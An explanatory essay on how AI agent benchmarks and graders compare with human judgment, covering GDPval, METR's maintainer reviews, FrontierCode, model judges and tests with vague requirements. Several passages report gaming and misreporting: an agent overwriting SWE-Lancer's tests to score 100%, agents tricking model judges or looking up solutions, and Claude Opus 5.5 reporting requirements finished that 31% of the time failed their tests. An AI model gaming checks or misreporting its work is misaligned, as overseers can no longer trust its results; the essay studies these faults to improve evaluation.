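A benchmark graded by people can include tasks that a program can't mark. OpenAI took this approach with GDPval, which it released in September 2025. From the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, OpenAI chose 44 occupations that have high total wages and involve mostly digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220, five for each occupation. Experts from the same occupation grade a model's work by comparing it with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

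In Wang and colleagues' classification, the 220 public tasks cover 11 of the 23 job families and 24 of the 41 skills. SWE-bench, a software benchmark with ten times as many tasks, covers only three job families and seven skills.

But GDPval leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. The instructions also supply the full context, and the model gets one attempt. So GDPval allows tasks that a program can't grade, but it still requires complete instructions. The accounting firm's client plan still wouldn't qualify, because much of the difficulty comes from what the partner hasn't said.

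Occupations chosen by total wages don't match any particular firm's work either. Accountants and auditors are one of the 44 occupations, so the accounting firm could read the five public tasks from its own trade in an afternoon and judge how closely they resemble its work. That would probably be more useful than the overall score.

GDPval's main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work is at least as good as the professional's. It doesn't measure whether the work is good enough to use. A draft can be worse than the professional's and still be usable, and the better of two poor drafts may be useless.

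The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, comes closer to measuring acceptance. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields including architecture, video, product design and game development. The projects took them about 29 hours on average. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and evaluators compare its output with the freelancer's to decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

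The index excludes work that requires talking with the client, such as tutoring, or working with a team, such as managing a project. Clients also filter the work before it reaches the index, because people who hire a stranger through a website generally choose work they can describe in a brief and keep in-house the work that depends on knowing the company. Freelance projects are therefore likely to be better specified than employees' work, however hard they are to do.

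GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both sample valuable digital work and rely on human judgment, but their first results were very far apart. Claude Opus 4.1 did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of GDPval comparisons, while Manus, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, produced acceptable work for 2.5% of projects. The benchmarks differ in both their grading standards and their tasks. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, whereas the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects often end in a video or a three-dimensional model, which the agents of 2025 struggled to produce. A buyer who saw only one benchmark would have formed a very different view of what agents could do from a buyer who saw only the other.

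Neither result describes the agents on sale in late 2026. OpenAI had already reported 70.9% on GDPval for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and that model is now several generations old. Newer GDPval scores are hard to compare with the early ones because the test has several versions. *Occamy-1.0* used 207 tasks after leaving out 13 that its own set-up couldn't run or grade properly. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis selected and revised tasks for its version, GDPval-AA v2, but didn't publish the changes.

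Leaving out 13 of the 220 tasks (5.9%) can't change a model's score by more than 5.9 points if the grading stays the same. Outsiders can't calculate a similar limit for GDPval-AA v2 because they don't know how many tasks Artificial Analysis rewrote or whether it made the instructions clearer.

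## Comparing automatic grades with the judgment of people who would use the work

A benchmark with exactly the accounting firm's mix of tasks could still mislead the firm if its automatic grader passed work that the accountants would send back. The direct way to measure this error is to have people who would use the agents' work judge it, then compare their judgments with the automatic grades.

### How to run the comparison

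The reviewers should be people who would use or maintain the work, such as accountants for client letters and maintainers for code. They should answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether they would send the letter as it is, because a mark out of ten doesn't show whether the work is good enough to use. They shouldn't know how the automatic grader marked an output or whether an agent produced it. Some of the outputs should be human work that colleagues have already accepted, because strict reviewers will reject some of that too.

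Reviewers also need to see some outputs that the grader failed. Otherwise the comparison can find bad work that passed, but not good work that failed. Let x be the share of passed outputs that reviewers accept, and y the share of failed outputs that they accept. With g as the automatic pass rate, the acceptance rate under test conditions is

a = gx + (1 − g)y

and the grading error is

g − a = g(1 − x) − (1 − g)y

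The term g(1 − x) is bad work that passed, and (1 − g)y is good work that failed.

Suppose the firm's agent scored 78%, as before. The accountants review 60 passed outputs and 40 failed ones, and they accept 43 of the passed outputs and 4 of the failed ones. The estimated acceptance rate for the whole benchmark is 0.78 × 43/60 + 0.22 × 4/40 = 0.58, so the estimated grading error is 0.20. If the firm had reviewed only the passed outputs and assumed that the failed ones were all useless, it would have estimated the error at 0.22. With 100 reviews, the estimate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the passed outputs, which make up most of the benchmark, so extra reviews should go mostly to those.

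### What maintainers thought of code that had passed its tests

METR's 2026 review of agents' code followed most of this procedure. METR recruited four maintainers by email, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which produces documentation) and one from pytest (which runs software tests). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged at the time. METR didn't tell them which were which. They either accepted each patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

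The review differed slightly from a normal one. The usual automatic checks couldn't run on the old versions of the projects that METR used, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. This may have made them more trusting. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The maintainers could also have recognised some of the human patches, since the projects already contain them.

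The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had previously merged all of them. They still rated these patches, on average, about 90% of the way to mergeable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches.

On average, the agents' automatic pass rate was 34.9 percentage points above the rate at which maintainers accepted their work. Part of that gap arises because maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches, so METR divided each acceptance rate by 0.68, the share of human patches they accepted. If maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68 = 50%. The automatic pass rate needs no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests. The adjusted gap is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in which patches the maintainers saw.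 Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't fix the problem, even though they had passed the tests. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. This narrowed the raw gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so pickiness over details explains some, but not most, of the gap.

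The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so pytest's larger gap may be due to the project's high standards or to an unusually strict reviewer. A firm that runs its own comparison should have two people judge some of the same outputs.

These results are all for first drafts, so METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review, and it thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. A firm whose staff can send work back to an agent should also measure how much of the work is acceptable after a round or two of comments, and how long staff spend writing those comments.

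METR also measures progress by the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, and the choice of grader has a large effect on this measure. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the length was about 50 minutes when the tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. These estimates are less stable than METR's usual ones because the issues in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths.

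### What the adjustment assumes

Dividing by 0.68 is correct if maintainers turn down 32% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. More generally, suppose they accept a share s of good patches and a share f of bad ones. If p is the share of patches that are good, they accept sp + f(1 − p) of the total. Solving for p gives

p = (share accepted − f) ÷ (s − f)

With s = 0.68 and f = 0, a model's score of 34% becomes 50% after adjustment, as in METR's calculation. If the maintainers also accept one bad patch in ten (f = 0.10), the adjusted score is (0.34 − 0.10) ÷ (0.68 − 0.10) = 41%. METR's adjustment would then overstate the agents' performance, and the true gap would be larger than 24.2 points.

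The baseline also comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty, but the gap is well above zero at both ends of that range.

A project manager who wants to know how many of an agent's patches reviewers will send back should use the raw acceptance rate, since real reviewers are inconsistent too. Someone choosing between an agent and a new programmer should use the adjusted rate, because reviewers would also send back some of the programmer's work.

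METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed its tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue (3.7%). If that share holds for all failed patches, the assumption lowers the acceptance rate by less than 2 points. METR didn't choose these patches at random, but even a share of 19%, roughly the highest consistent with one case in 27, would account for only 8 points of the raw gap. Valid work may fail more often on benchmarks whose builders, unlike those of SWE-bench Verified, didn't have people screen out unfair tests.

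### Whether the gap is growing

The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic pass rate. With a standard error of 5.5, the true difference could be anywhere from −1 to 20 points a year. The trend lines are based on only five models, and leaving out GPT-5, whose code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models, more than halves the estimate. The trend also varied by project. The gap widened by over 20 points a year in Sphinx and pytest but narrowed by 12 points a year in scikit-learn.

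Even if the gap were widening, that wouldn't show that the tests were getting worse. If maintainers always accept 60% of the patches that pass, the gap is 16 points when 40% of attempts pass and 32 points when 80% pass, even though a passing patch is equally likely to be accepted in both cases.

METR's figures fit this pattern. They imply that the automatic pass rate rose by about 28 points a year and that, after the adjustment, maintainers accepted about 58% of what passed. If that share had stayed constant, the gap would have grown by about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR found. Forecasters correcting for lenient tests would probably do better to multiply a score by a constant than to subtract a fixed number of points.

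### Rejected work can still save time

Work that falls short of acceptance may still be useful, and METR's 2025 *Research Update* gives a rough idea of how useful. METR asked an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to resolve 18 issues from two large open-source projects that had featured in its trial of how AI affects developers' productivity. The agent's code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none was ready to merge.

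Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The original maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue, so starting from the agent's patch might have saved about two-thirds of the work, not counting the time to read the patch and find its faults. By the same estimates, the 11 patches that failed the tests needed about 48 minutes each, which would still have been quicker than starting again.

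These estimates are very rough, and METR calls them subjective. Four patches are also too few to establish an acceptance rate. If the true rate were 50%, reviewers would still reject all four 6% of the time.

The two studies also used different standards. The 2025 study counted a patch without adequate tests as unready, whereas the maintainers in the 2026 study ignored missing tests. The 2025 patches were also far larger, with human versions averaging over 500 lines, compared with 17 in 2026. Both projects required better documentation and testing than most software projects do, which would lower the acceptance rate, but the issues may have been unusually clearly scoped, which would raise it.

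### Graders that measure the wrong thing

The tests in METR's studies measured something worthwhile but incomplete, while some graders have cruder faults. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It is organised around two conditions. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and the grader should pass an output only if the agent has completed the task. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated the first condition and seven violated the second.

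τ-bench, for example, tests agents on customer service. Some customers ask for things that the company's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. The grader checks whether the booking has changed, so an agent that does nothing at all passes. These tasks make up 38% of τ-bench's airline section and 6% of its retail section. A do-nothing agent therefore scores 38% on the airline section, more than an agent running on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

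An agent that reads the rules and correctly refuses a forbidden request deserves to pass, so not every airline score is 38 points too high. But an agent that does nothing whenever a request is forbidden, and handles only 30% of the other requests, would score 57%, and nobody could tell from the score how many of its passes came from doing nothing.

OSWorld, which tests agents on using a computer, had the opposite problem: agents could do a task correctly and still fail. In its Chrome browser section, 13 of the 46 tasks relied on live websites that had changed since the builders wrote the grader. This lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 points, though it lowered the agent's overall score by much less. Reviewers who looked only at passed outputs would have missed the fault.

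The ten benchmarks had other faults that inflated scores. KernelBench, which asks agents to write fast code for graphics chips, tested that code on inputs with different values but always the same shape. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

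Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. Its grader had counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had never run. Fixing this and one other fault removed an overestimate of 33 points. The figures for τ-bench and OSWorld apply to the versions that Zhu and colleagues tested in 2025, so anyone relying on a score from either needs to know which version produced it.

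Many of these faults are easy to find before human review. An evaluator can run an agent that does nothing and check that it fails almost every task, then submit a known correct solution to each task and check that it passes. Zhu and colleagues also recommend investigating odd results, such as agents that pass hard tasks but fail easy ones.

### FrontierCode

Human review is slow and expensive, so Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to write maintainers' judgment into a grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For each one, the maintainer listed what they would look for in a patch before merging it. Some requirements are blockers, which a patch must meet, while others, such as readability, wouldn't necessarily stop a merge.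 A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of requirements it meets.

The grader uses ordinary tests to check whether the code works. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on the faulty code doesn't detect the fault. Other checks limit which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add. A language model reviews the code's design and readability.

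One task shows what tests alone can miss. The agent has to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The program prints the same text either way, so ordinary tests would pass. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker.

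Each task's author also tests its grader by writing a deliberately bad patch to see whether it can pass, and a correct but unusual one to see whether it fails. They also write four patches of different quality to check that the scores distinguish between them.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) keeps this approach but draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a second instance of a bug when the request mentions only one. The table compares its scores with those from the previous version.

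| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

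Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the highest score in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The drops vary widely, and SWE-2 fell from third place among these models to sixth. Subtracting the same number of points from every model's old score would therefore have given the wrong order. But Cognition changed the tasks and the grading at the same time, so the table can't show how much of each drop comes from stricter grading.

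The scores are not acceptance rates, because a patch that clears every blocker can still score less than 100%. All other patches score zero, so the share of patches that clear the blockers is at least as high as the score. If the patches that clear them average 85%, a score of 49.1% means that about 58% cleared them.

FrontierCode may also be stricter than real maintainers. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits kept finding faults in the merged patches. Similarly, METR's maintainers rejected 32% of patches that their own projects had merged. If many merged patches would fail FrontierCode's blockers, its scores understate how much of an agent's code a real project would accept. Running the merged patches through the grader would settle this, as the 47 human patches did for METR.

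Outsiders can't easily run that check. Cognition said in June that it had no plans to publish the tasks, since models might then train on them. That is sensible, but buyers then have to trust the grading of a company that sells a coding agent. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a benchmark review by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

Epoch AI also explains in its entry that version 1.1 gives zero to any run in which the agent looked up the solution online. Reviewers who see only the finished patch would probably miss the lookup. In its 2025 study, METR excluded several runs in which the agent had come across the human developer's patch on GitHub.

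### Partial credit and usable work

Partial credit can make unusable work look nearly good enough, which is a reason to give zero to a patch that fails a blocker, even though that can seem harsh. Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards it expects of employees. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two-thirds of the requirements, with an average score of 65%. A reader could easily mistake this for the share of the work that the agents can do.

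Hong (2026) tried newer models the following month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met the standard for an employee. Similarly, at the accounting firm, a letter that met nine of the accountant's ten requirements but gave the wrong tax deadline would score 90%, and the accountant still couldn't send it. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are too few to predict results elsewhere, but they come from people who would have used the work.

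### When a language model can stand in for the human judge

Many practitioners in *Measuring Agents in Production* already use a language model as a judge. A model can read a thousand letters overnight and assess qualities, such as tone, that are hard to test with ordinary code.

Zhu and colleagues say that evaluators who use a model as a judge should have evidence that it is accurate, consistent and agrees with people, and should design it so that agents can't trick it. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, used a model as a judge without checking its accuracy. When the correct response was to say that no answer existed, the judge accepted an empty reply. This error and a fault in WebArena's text matching inflated scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

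FrontierCode uses a model judge more narrowly. Lu and colleagues prefer ordinary tests wherever a program can check the work, and use a model to judge qualities such as readability. When an agent has chosen a different but reasonable name for a function, a model adapts the tests, which are then run as usual. This avoids failing good work over a name, but the model could also change a test so much that bad work passes.

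To check a judge, the firm can have its accountants and the model mark the same outputs. The firm needs to know how often the model passes good letters and how often it passes bad ones. These are the s and f of the earlier formula, with the model in place of the maintainers. The overall rate of agreement isn't enough, because if 90% of the letters are acceptable, a judge that passes every letter agrees with the accountants 90% of the time without ever catching a bad one.

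Suppose the accountants mark 100 letters and find 40 acceptable. The judge passes 36 of the 40 acceptable letters (s = 0.90) and 18 of the 60 unacceptable ones (f = 0.30). The judge then marks a new batch of 1,000 letters and passes 57% of them. The estimated acceptance rate is (0.57 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 45%, which is 12 points below the judge's own figure.

This estimate has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, even though the judge graded a thousand letters, because the firm can use only 100 letters to work out how often the judge is wrong. If the accountants had graded 100 letters from the new batch themselves, the margin would have been about 10 points. A judge this unreliable is useful only if the firm can reuse the same 100 human verdicts for later batches.

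The formula correctly estimates how many letters the accountants would accept only while the judge keeps making mistakes at the same rate. Suppose the firm switches to an agent that writes in a more confident tone, and the judge now passes 60% of the bad letters. The accountants would still accept 45% of the letters, but the formula would put the figure above 70%. So the firm should repeat the human check whenever it changes the agent, the judge or the kind of letter.

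Training an agent on a model judge's marks can make this problem worse, because the agent may learn what that judge overlooks. Evaluators would then need a different judge, or people, to find out whether the work had improved. METR suggests that if model judges gave useful feedback on messy work, developers could train agents on more than tests can measure, and the gap between tests and human review might close.

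Some judges also lack information that the user has. A model that sees only the request for the difficult client's plan can't take into account that the client disliked last year's advice. It might pass good and bad plans about equally often, which would make s and f nearly the same, and the formula would then divide by a number close to zero. The firm could give the judge last year's correspondence, which would help if it explains the client's complaint. If only the partner knows the reason, she will have to read the plans herself.

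## Testing agents on incomplete or scattered instructions

A benchmark of mostly exact tasks overstates an agent's success in an office only if the agent does worse on vague tasks. The accounting firm's agent did worse on them, but its acceptance rates were hypothetical, and real agents may differ.

Since 2025, researchers have tested agents by leaving details out of their instructions, or by scattering the details among colleagues, documents and customer profiles for the agents to collect. Agents mostly do worse under these conditions. But vague tasks also tend to be longer and harder than exact ones, and only some of the experiments can separate the effect of vagueness from the effects of length and difficulty.

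### How training could make agents worse at vague work

One reason to expect a difference is the way developers train agents. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores each of the model's attempts at a task. Suppose the model makes eight attempts to repair a faulty program, and three pass the tests. A common method gives each attempt a reward of 1 for passing or 0 for failing, then subtracts the average, which here is 0.375. The three successes then score +0.625 and the five failures −0.375. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely. Developers can repeat this over thousands of tasks without marking the work by hand.

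The model learns from differences in reward between its attempts, so it learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts get the same reward. A client plan that no program can score is also useless for training, because it gives no rewards to compare.

Such training may also discourage questions. For the tests to be fair, the instructions have to contain everything the tests check, so the model has little to gain by asking for more. If nobody is there to reply, asking only uses up a turn. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that Alibaba's coding model Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question when details were missing, even after a prompt told it that it needed them to succeed. They suspect its training is the cause, but they didn't compare models trained in different ways.

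Developers may be able to extend training to other work by using a language model as the judge, but how far depends on how accurately the model grades. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) put agents to work for a day in a simulated organisation, then had a language model grade the day against a list of checks specific to the task. When five models graded the same kind of work without the list, four of them missed more than half of the failed runs, so training with one of those four as the judge would reward a lot of bad work.

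Someone still has to write down what counts as success, but only the judge needs to see it. Developers could write a complete specification, give the agent a vague version, and reward it for finding out the rest. This works with ordinary tests as well as model judges. If agents handle vague requests badly because of their training, the weakness may therefore be fairly easy to fix. This would help less with a client plan whose author can't say what she wants.

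### The same task with and without the details

An agent might do worse on a client plan than on an invoice because the plan is vague, but also because it is longer or needs more skill. The best way to separate these is to give the agent the same task in three settings:

- Full: the agent gets complete instructions.
- Hidden: someone removes important details, and the agent can't ask about them.
- Interaction: the details are missing, but the agent can question someone who knows them.

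The work and the tests are the same in every setting, so neither length nor difficulty can explain a difference in scores. The drop in score from Full to Hidden measures the effect of the missing details, and the gain from Hidden to Interaction measures how much of that drop the agent recovers by asking.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested agents on incomplete instructions using the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They first published the work in February 2025 and later added newer models. GPT-4o wrote a summary of each issue that described the general problem but left out the details needed to solve it. In the Interaction setting, GPT-4o also played the person who had reported the issue. It was supposed to answer only from the full issue text, the developers' discussion and the names of the files to change. The agent had to ask questions, but could do so at most three times.

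All six models did worst in the Hidden setting, better in the Interaction setting and best in the Full setting. The differences between Interaction and the other two settings were statistically significant for every model. When allowed to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full instructions. The same figure was about 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1.

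These percentages can make asking look more effective than it is. Suppose an agent solves 50% of issues with full instructions, 25% with details hidden, and 40% when it can ask about the hidden details. Asking brings it to 80% of its full-instruction success rate, but recovers only 15 of the 25 percentage points it lost, or 60%. The order of the three settings is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps, because the paper gives inconsistent rates for the two newest models it tests. For Claude Sonnet 4 with questions allowed, the text gives 41.8%, while a table implies about 62%.

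The experiment shows that missing details lower success, but it probably overstates how much vague requests do so in practice. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that issues people had actually written vaguely contained more error messages, code and other technical detail than the summaries used in the experiment. The Full setting also gave agents more information than usual, since it included the developers' discussion. And the tests never changed, so a sensible solution to a vague issue could fail because it didn't match the missing details, even though a maintainer might have accepted it.

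The Interaction setting has the opposite problem, because agents were told that details were missing and had to ask about them. In a second experiment, the researchers mixed complete issues with summaries and let the agents decide whether to ask questions. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about 56% of the summaries and, unnecessarily, about 8% of the complete issues. With a prompt that strongly encouraged questions, the figures were 82% and 3%. Only questions in the first three turns counted, so an agent that noticed a gap later got no credit.

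An agent's success on vague requests therefore depends on both whether it notices that information is missing and how it uses the answer when it asks. If an agent asks about 56% of vague issues, and solves 55% of those and 35% of the rest, it will solve about 46% overall. These models are several generations old, and Claude Code now sometimes stops to clarify a request without a special prompt.

A more recent benchmark, *SWE-Clar* (2026), applies the same idea to building new software for a client whose initial requirements are incomplete. It gives nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the same 100 tasks and compares three requirement conditions. It also scores an agent's understanding of the requirements separately from its software, which is useful because an agent can learn exactly what the client wants and still fail to build it.

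Some of the drop in such experiments may come from how a request is worded rather than from missing information. *Lost in the Request* (2026) changed only the wording of requests and kept the task and tools the same. With very formal wording, the share of tasks on which one agent took no action rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, which accounts for nearly all of its 12.2-point loss in accuracy. With indirect wording, the agent usually acted, but more of its actions were wrong or missing. The GPT-4o summaries in *Ambig-SWE* differ from the original issues in both style and content, so its results can't fully separate the effects of the two.

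### Scattering the requirements among 26 colleagues

In an office, the missing details are often spread across several people. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CoWork*, built a simulated software company to test whether agents can collect them. The benchmark has 101 assignments in 101 real software projects. An agent starts with a short handover note and has 26 simulated colleagues, each with their own responsibilities and limited knowledge. It has to find the requirements, resolve conflicts between them and write the code. Hidden tests then check the code.

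*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the set-up in more detail. The note averages a little over 200 words, and about six colleagues hold the key requirements. An agent has eight hours and can also search a project board, documents, old chats and past code changes. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes.

Lei and colleagues also gave two of the eleven models all the requirements at the start, so the study includes a paired comparison for those two. In the table, the test figures for the full-requirements condition are approximate.

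| Model | Requirements | Target tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Scattered | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All given | 79% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | Scattered | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | All given | 55% | 1 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Scattered | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |

News coverage focused on the contrast between the first and last columns of figures, about 63% of tests but fewer than 8% of assignments. The first figure is the share of tests passed, while the second is the share of assignments in which nothing failed. The 55-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much working in a messy organisation reduces performance.

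Suppose a benchmark has 100 assignments with ten tests each. An agent that passes six or seven tests in every assignment could pass 63% of all the tests without completing a single assignment. An agent that passes every test in 63 assignments and none in the rest would have the same pass rate but complete 63 assignments. The gap between the share of tests passed and the share of assignments completed therefore depends on how the failures are spread across assignments, and it could exist even if every instruction were perfectly clear.

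Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, describes a similar contrast on a benchmark from the payments company Stripe. Agents that connected software to Stripe's payment system averaged 78.1% but met all the requirements in only 29.4% of attempts. Here too, part of the contrast comes from scoring the attempts in two ways.

The cost of scattering the requirements is the difference between rows for the same model. For both models, it was about 16 points on the tests and nothing on completed assignments. The second result doesn't mean that the missing information was unimportant. With so few completions, a real improvement of several points could easily have gone unnoticed. Completing an assignment is also very hard when it has many parts. If an assignment had 20 independent requirements, raising the chance of meeting each one from 63% to 79% would raise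 the chance of meeting them all from about 0.01% to 0.9%. (The real rates are higher, so failures must cluster in some assignments.)

According to Cornelißen, the reference solutions in SWE-CoWork add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average, across 60 files. The human patches from SWE-bench Verified in METR's review averaged 17 lines. Comparing an agent's scores on the two benchmarks therefore mostly means comparing its performance on small and large tasks.

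In its recorded runs, Claude Opus 5.5 put 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was that it never returned to its question in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. Yet 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement concerned one the agent already had. This fits the comparison with full instructions fairly well. GPT-6 Astra failed 37% of the tests when requirements were scattered, and giving it all of them at the start removed about 43% of those failures.

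Opus also reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests, so a manager could not rely on these reports without checking each one.

Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the colleagues, and nobody knows whether real colleagues would have been more helpful. They might have volunteered requirements that the agent hadn't asked about, or ignored its messages.

Requirements can also change during a project. *Take It From Here* (2026) had agents take over existing projects and work out the current requirements from old messages. Six agent set-ups each attempted 37 targets, and fully delivered the target in 11 of the 222 attempts (4.95%). In a separate condition that focused on carrying out the updated requirements, they did so in 18 attempts (8.11%). As in SWE-CoWork, agents failed most of the time even when they had less to find out. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) found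 that agents broke more existing code when users changed their minds, but it tested agents on only 11 tasks.

### Shopping for a customer who hasn't said everything

The assignments in SWE-CoWork are so long that few agents finish any. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tests scattered requirements on much smaller jobs. In each of its 662 tasks, an agent has to recommend one product from a catalogue of real Amazon listings. The customer has about ten requirements. On average, six are in the request, two are in a profile the agent can look up, and the customer reveals two only if the agent asks the right question.

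The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose an acceptable product in 57.1% of tasks. GPT-5.4 did so in 47.0%, although it met a larger share of the individual requirements (81.0% compared with 76.6%). Which of these agents ranks higher therefore depends on whether the evaluation counts completed tasks or individual requirements. Completed tasks are the more relevant measure for a customer who wants one product that meets every requirement.

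Every model met more of the requirements in the request than of those in the profile or those it had to ask about. GPT-5.4, for example, met 88.1% of the requirements in the request, 69.8% of those in the profile and 70.9% of those it had to ask about. Nearly all the models read the profile, so they missed its requirements mostly because they didn't use what they had read.

It is less clear how much the agents needed to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 asked the customer questions in at most about 20% of tasks, yet met 68.6% of the requirements it could learn only by asking. It must have met most of them by choosing a product that happened to have the right features. GPT-5.4 asked questions in every task and did only slightly better. Each task is built around one target product, so an agent can often find that product from the other requirements.

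The seven models chose an acceptable product less often when a request hinted at more requirements without stating them. On average, they succeeded 51.8% of the time when a request contained none or one of these implicit requirements, and 27.2% of the time when it contained three or more. Adding explicit requirements did not have the same effect, so the drop isn't simply due to longer lists of requirements.

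This is good evidence that vagueness matters, but a paired comparison would be better. The requests with many implicit requirements were for different products than the other requests, and some kinds of shopping are harder than others. Tasks that depended on customer reviews or general knowledge were among the hardest. Rewriting the same requests to state every requirement would show how much of the 24.6-point drop comes from vagueness.

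Du and colleagues chose the right product before they wrote the request, so their customers always know what they want. In the software experiments, too, somebody has the full issue or the list of requirements. This makes the work checkable even though the instructions are vague. But the accounting firm's partner may find out what she wants in a client plan only when she reads the first draft and dislikes it. None of these experiments test how an agent handles that kind of vagueness, and training with hidden specifications would help least with it.

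### Tasks from companies and simulated offices

Other benchmarks collect work that is vague to begin with. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their main business, and keeps the ambiguous requests, mixed file formats and unstated expert knowledge that came with the work. It also surveys 27 companies with AI products, about a quarter of which had no explicit criteria for judging their agents.

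The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, averaged 64.41 out of 100. This average is not the share of tasks that a company would accept. The same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex, so changing the software around the model lowered its score by 11 points even though the instructions stayed the same. Results also varied by field, from 62.0 for technology research to 30.0 for human resources.

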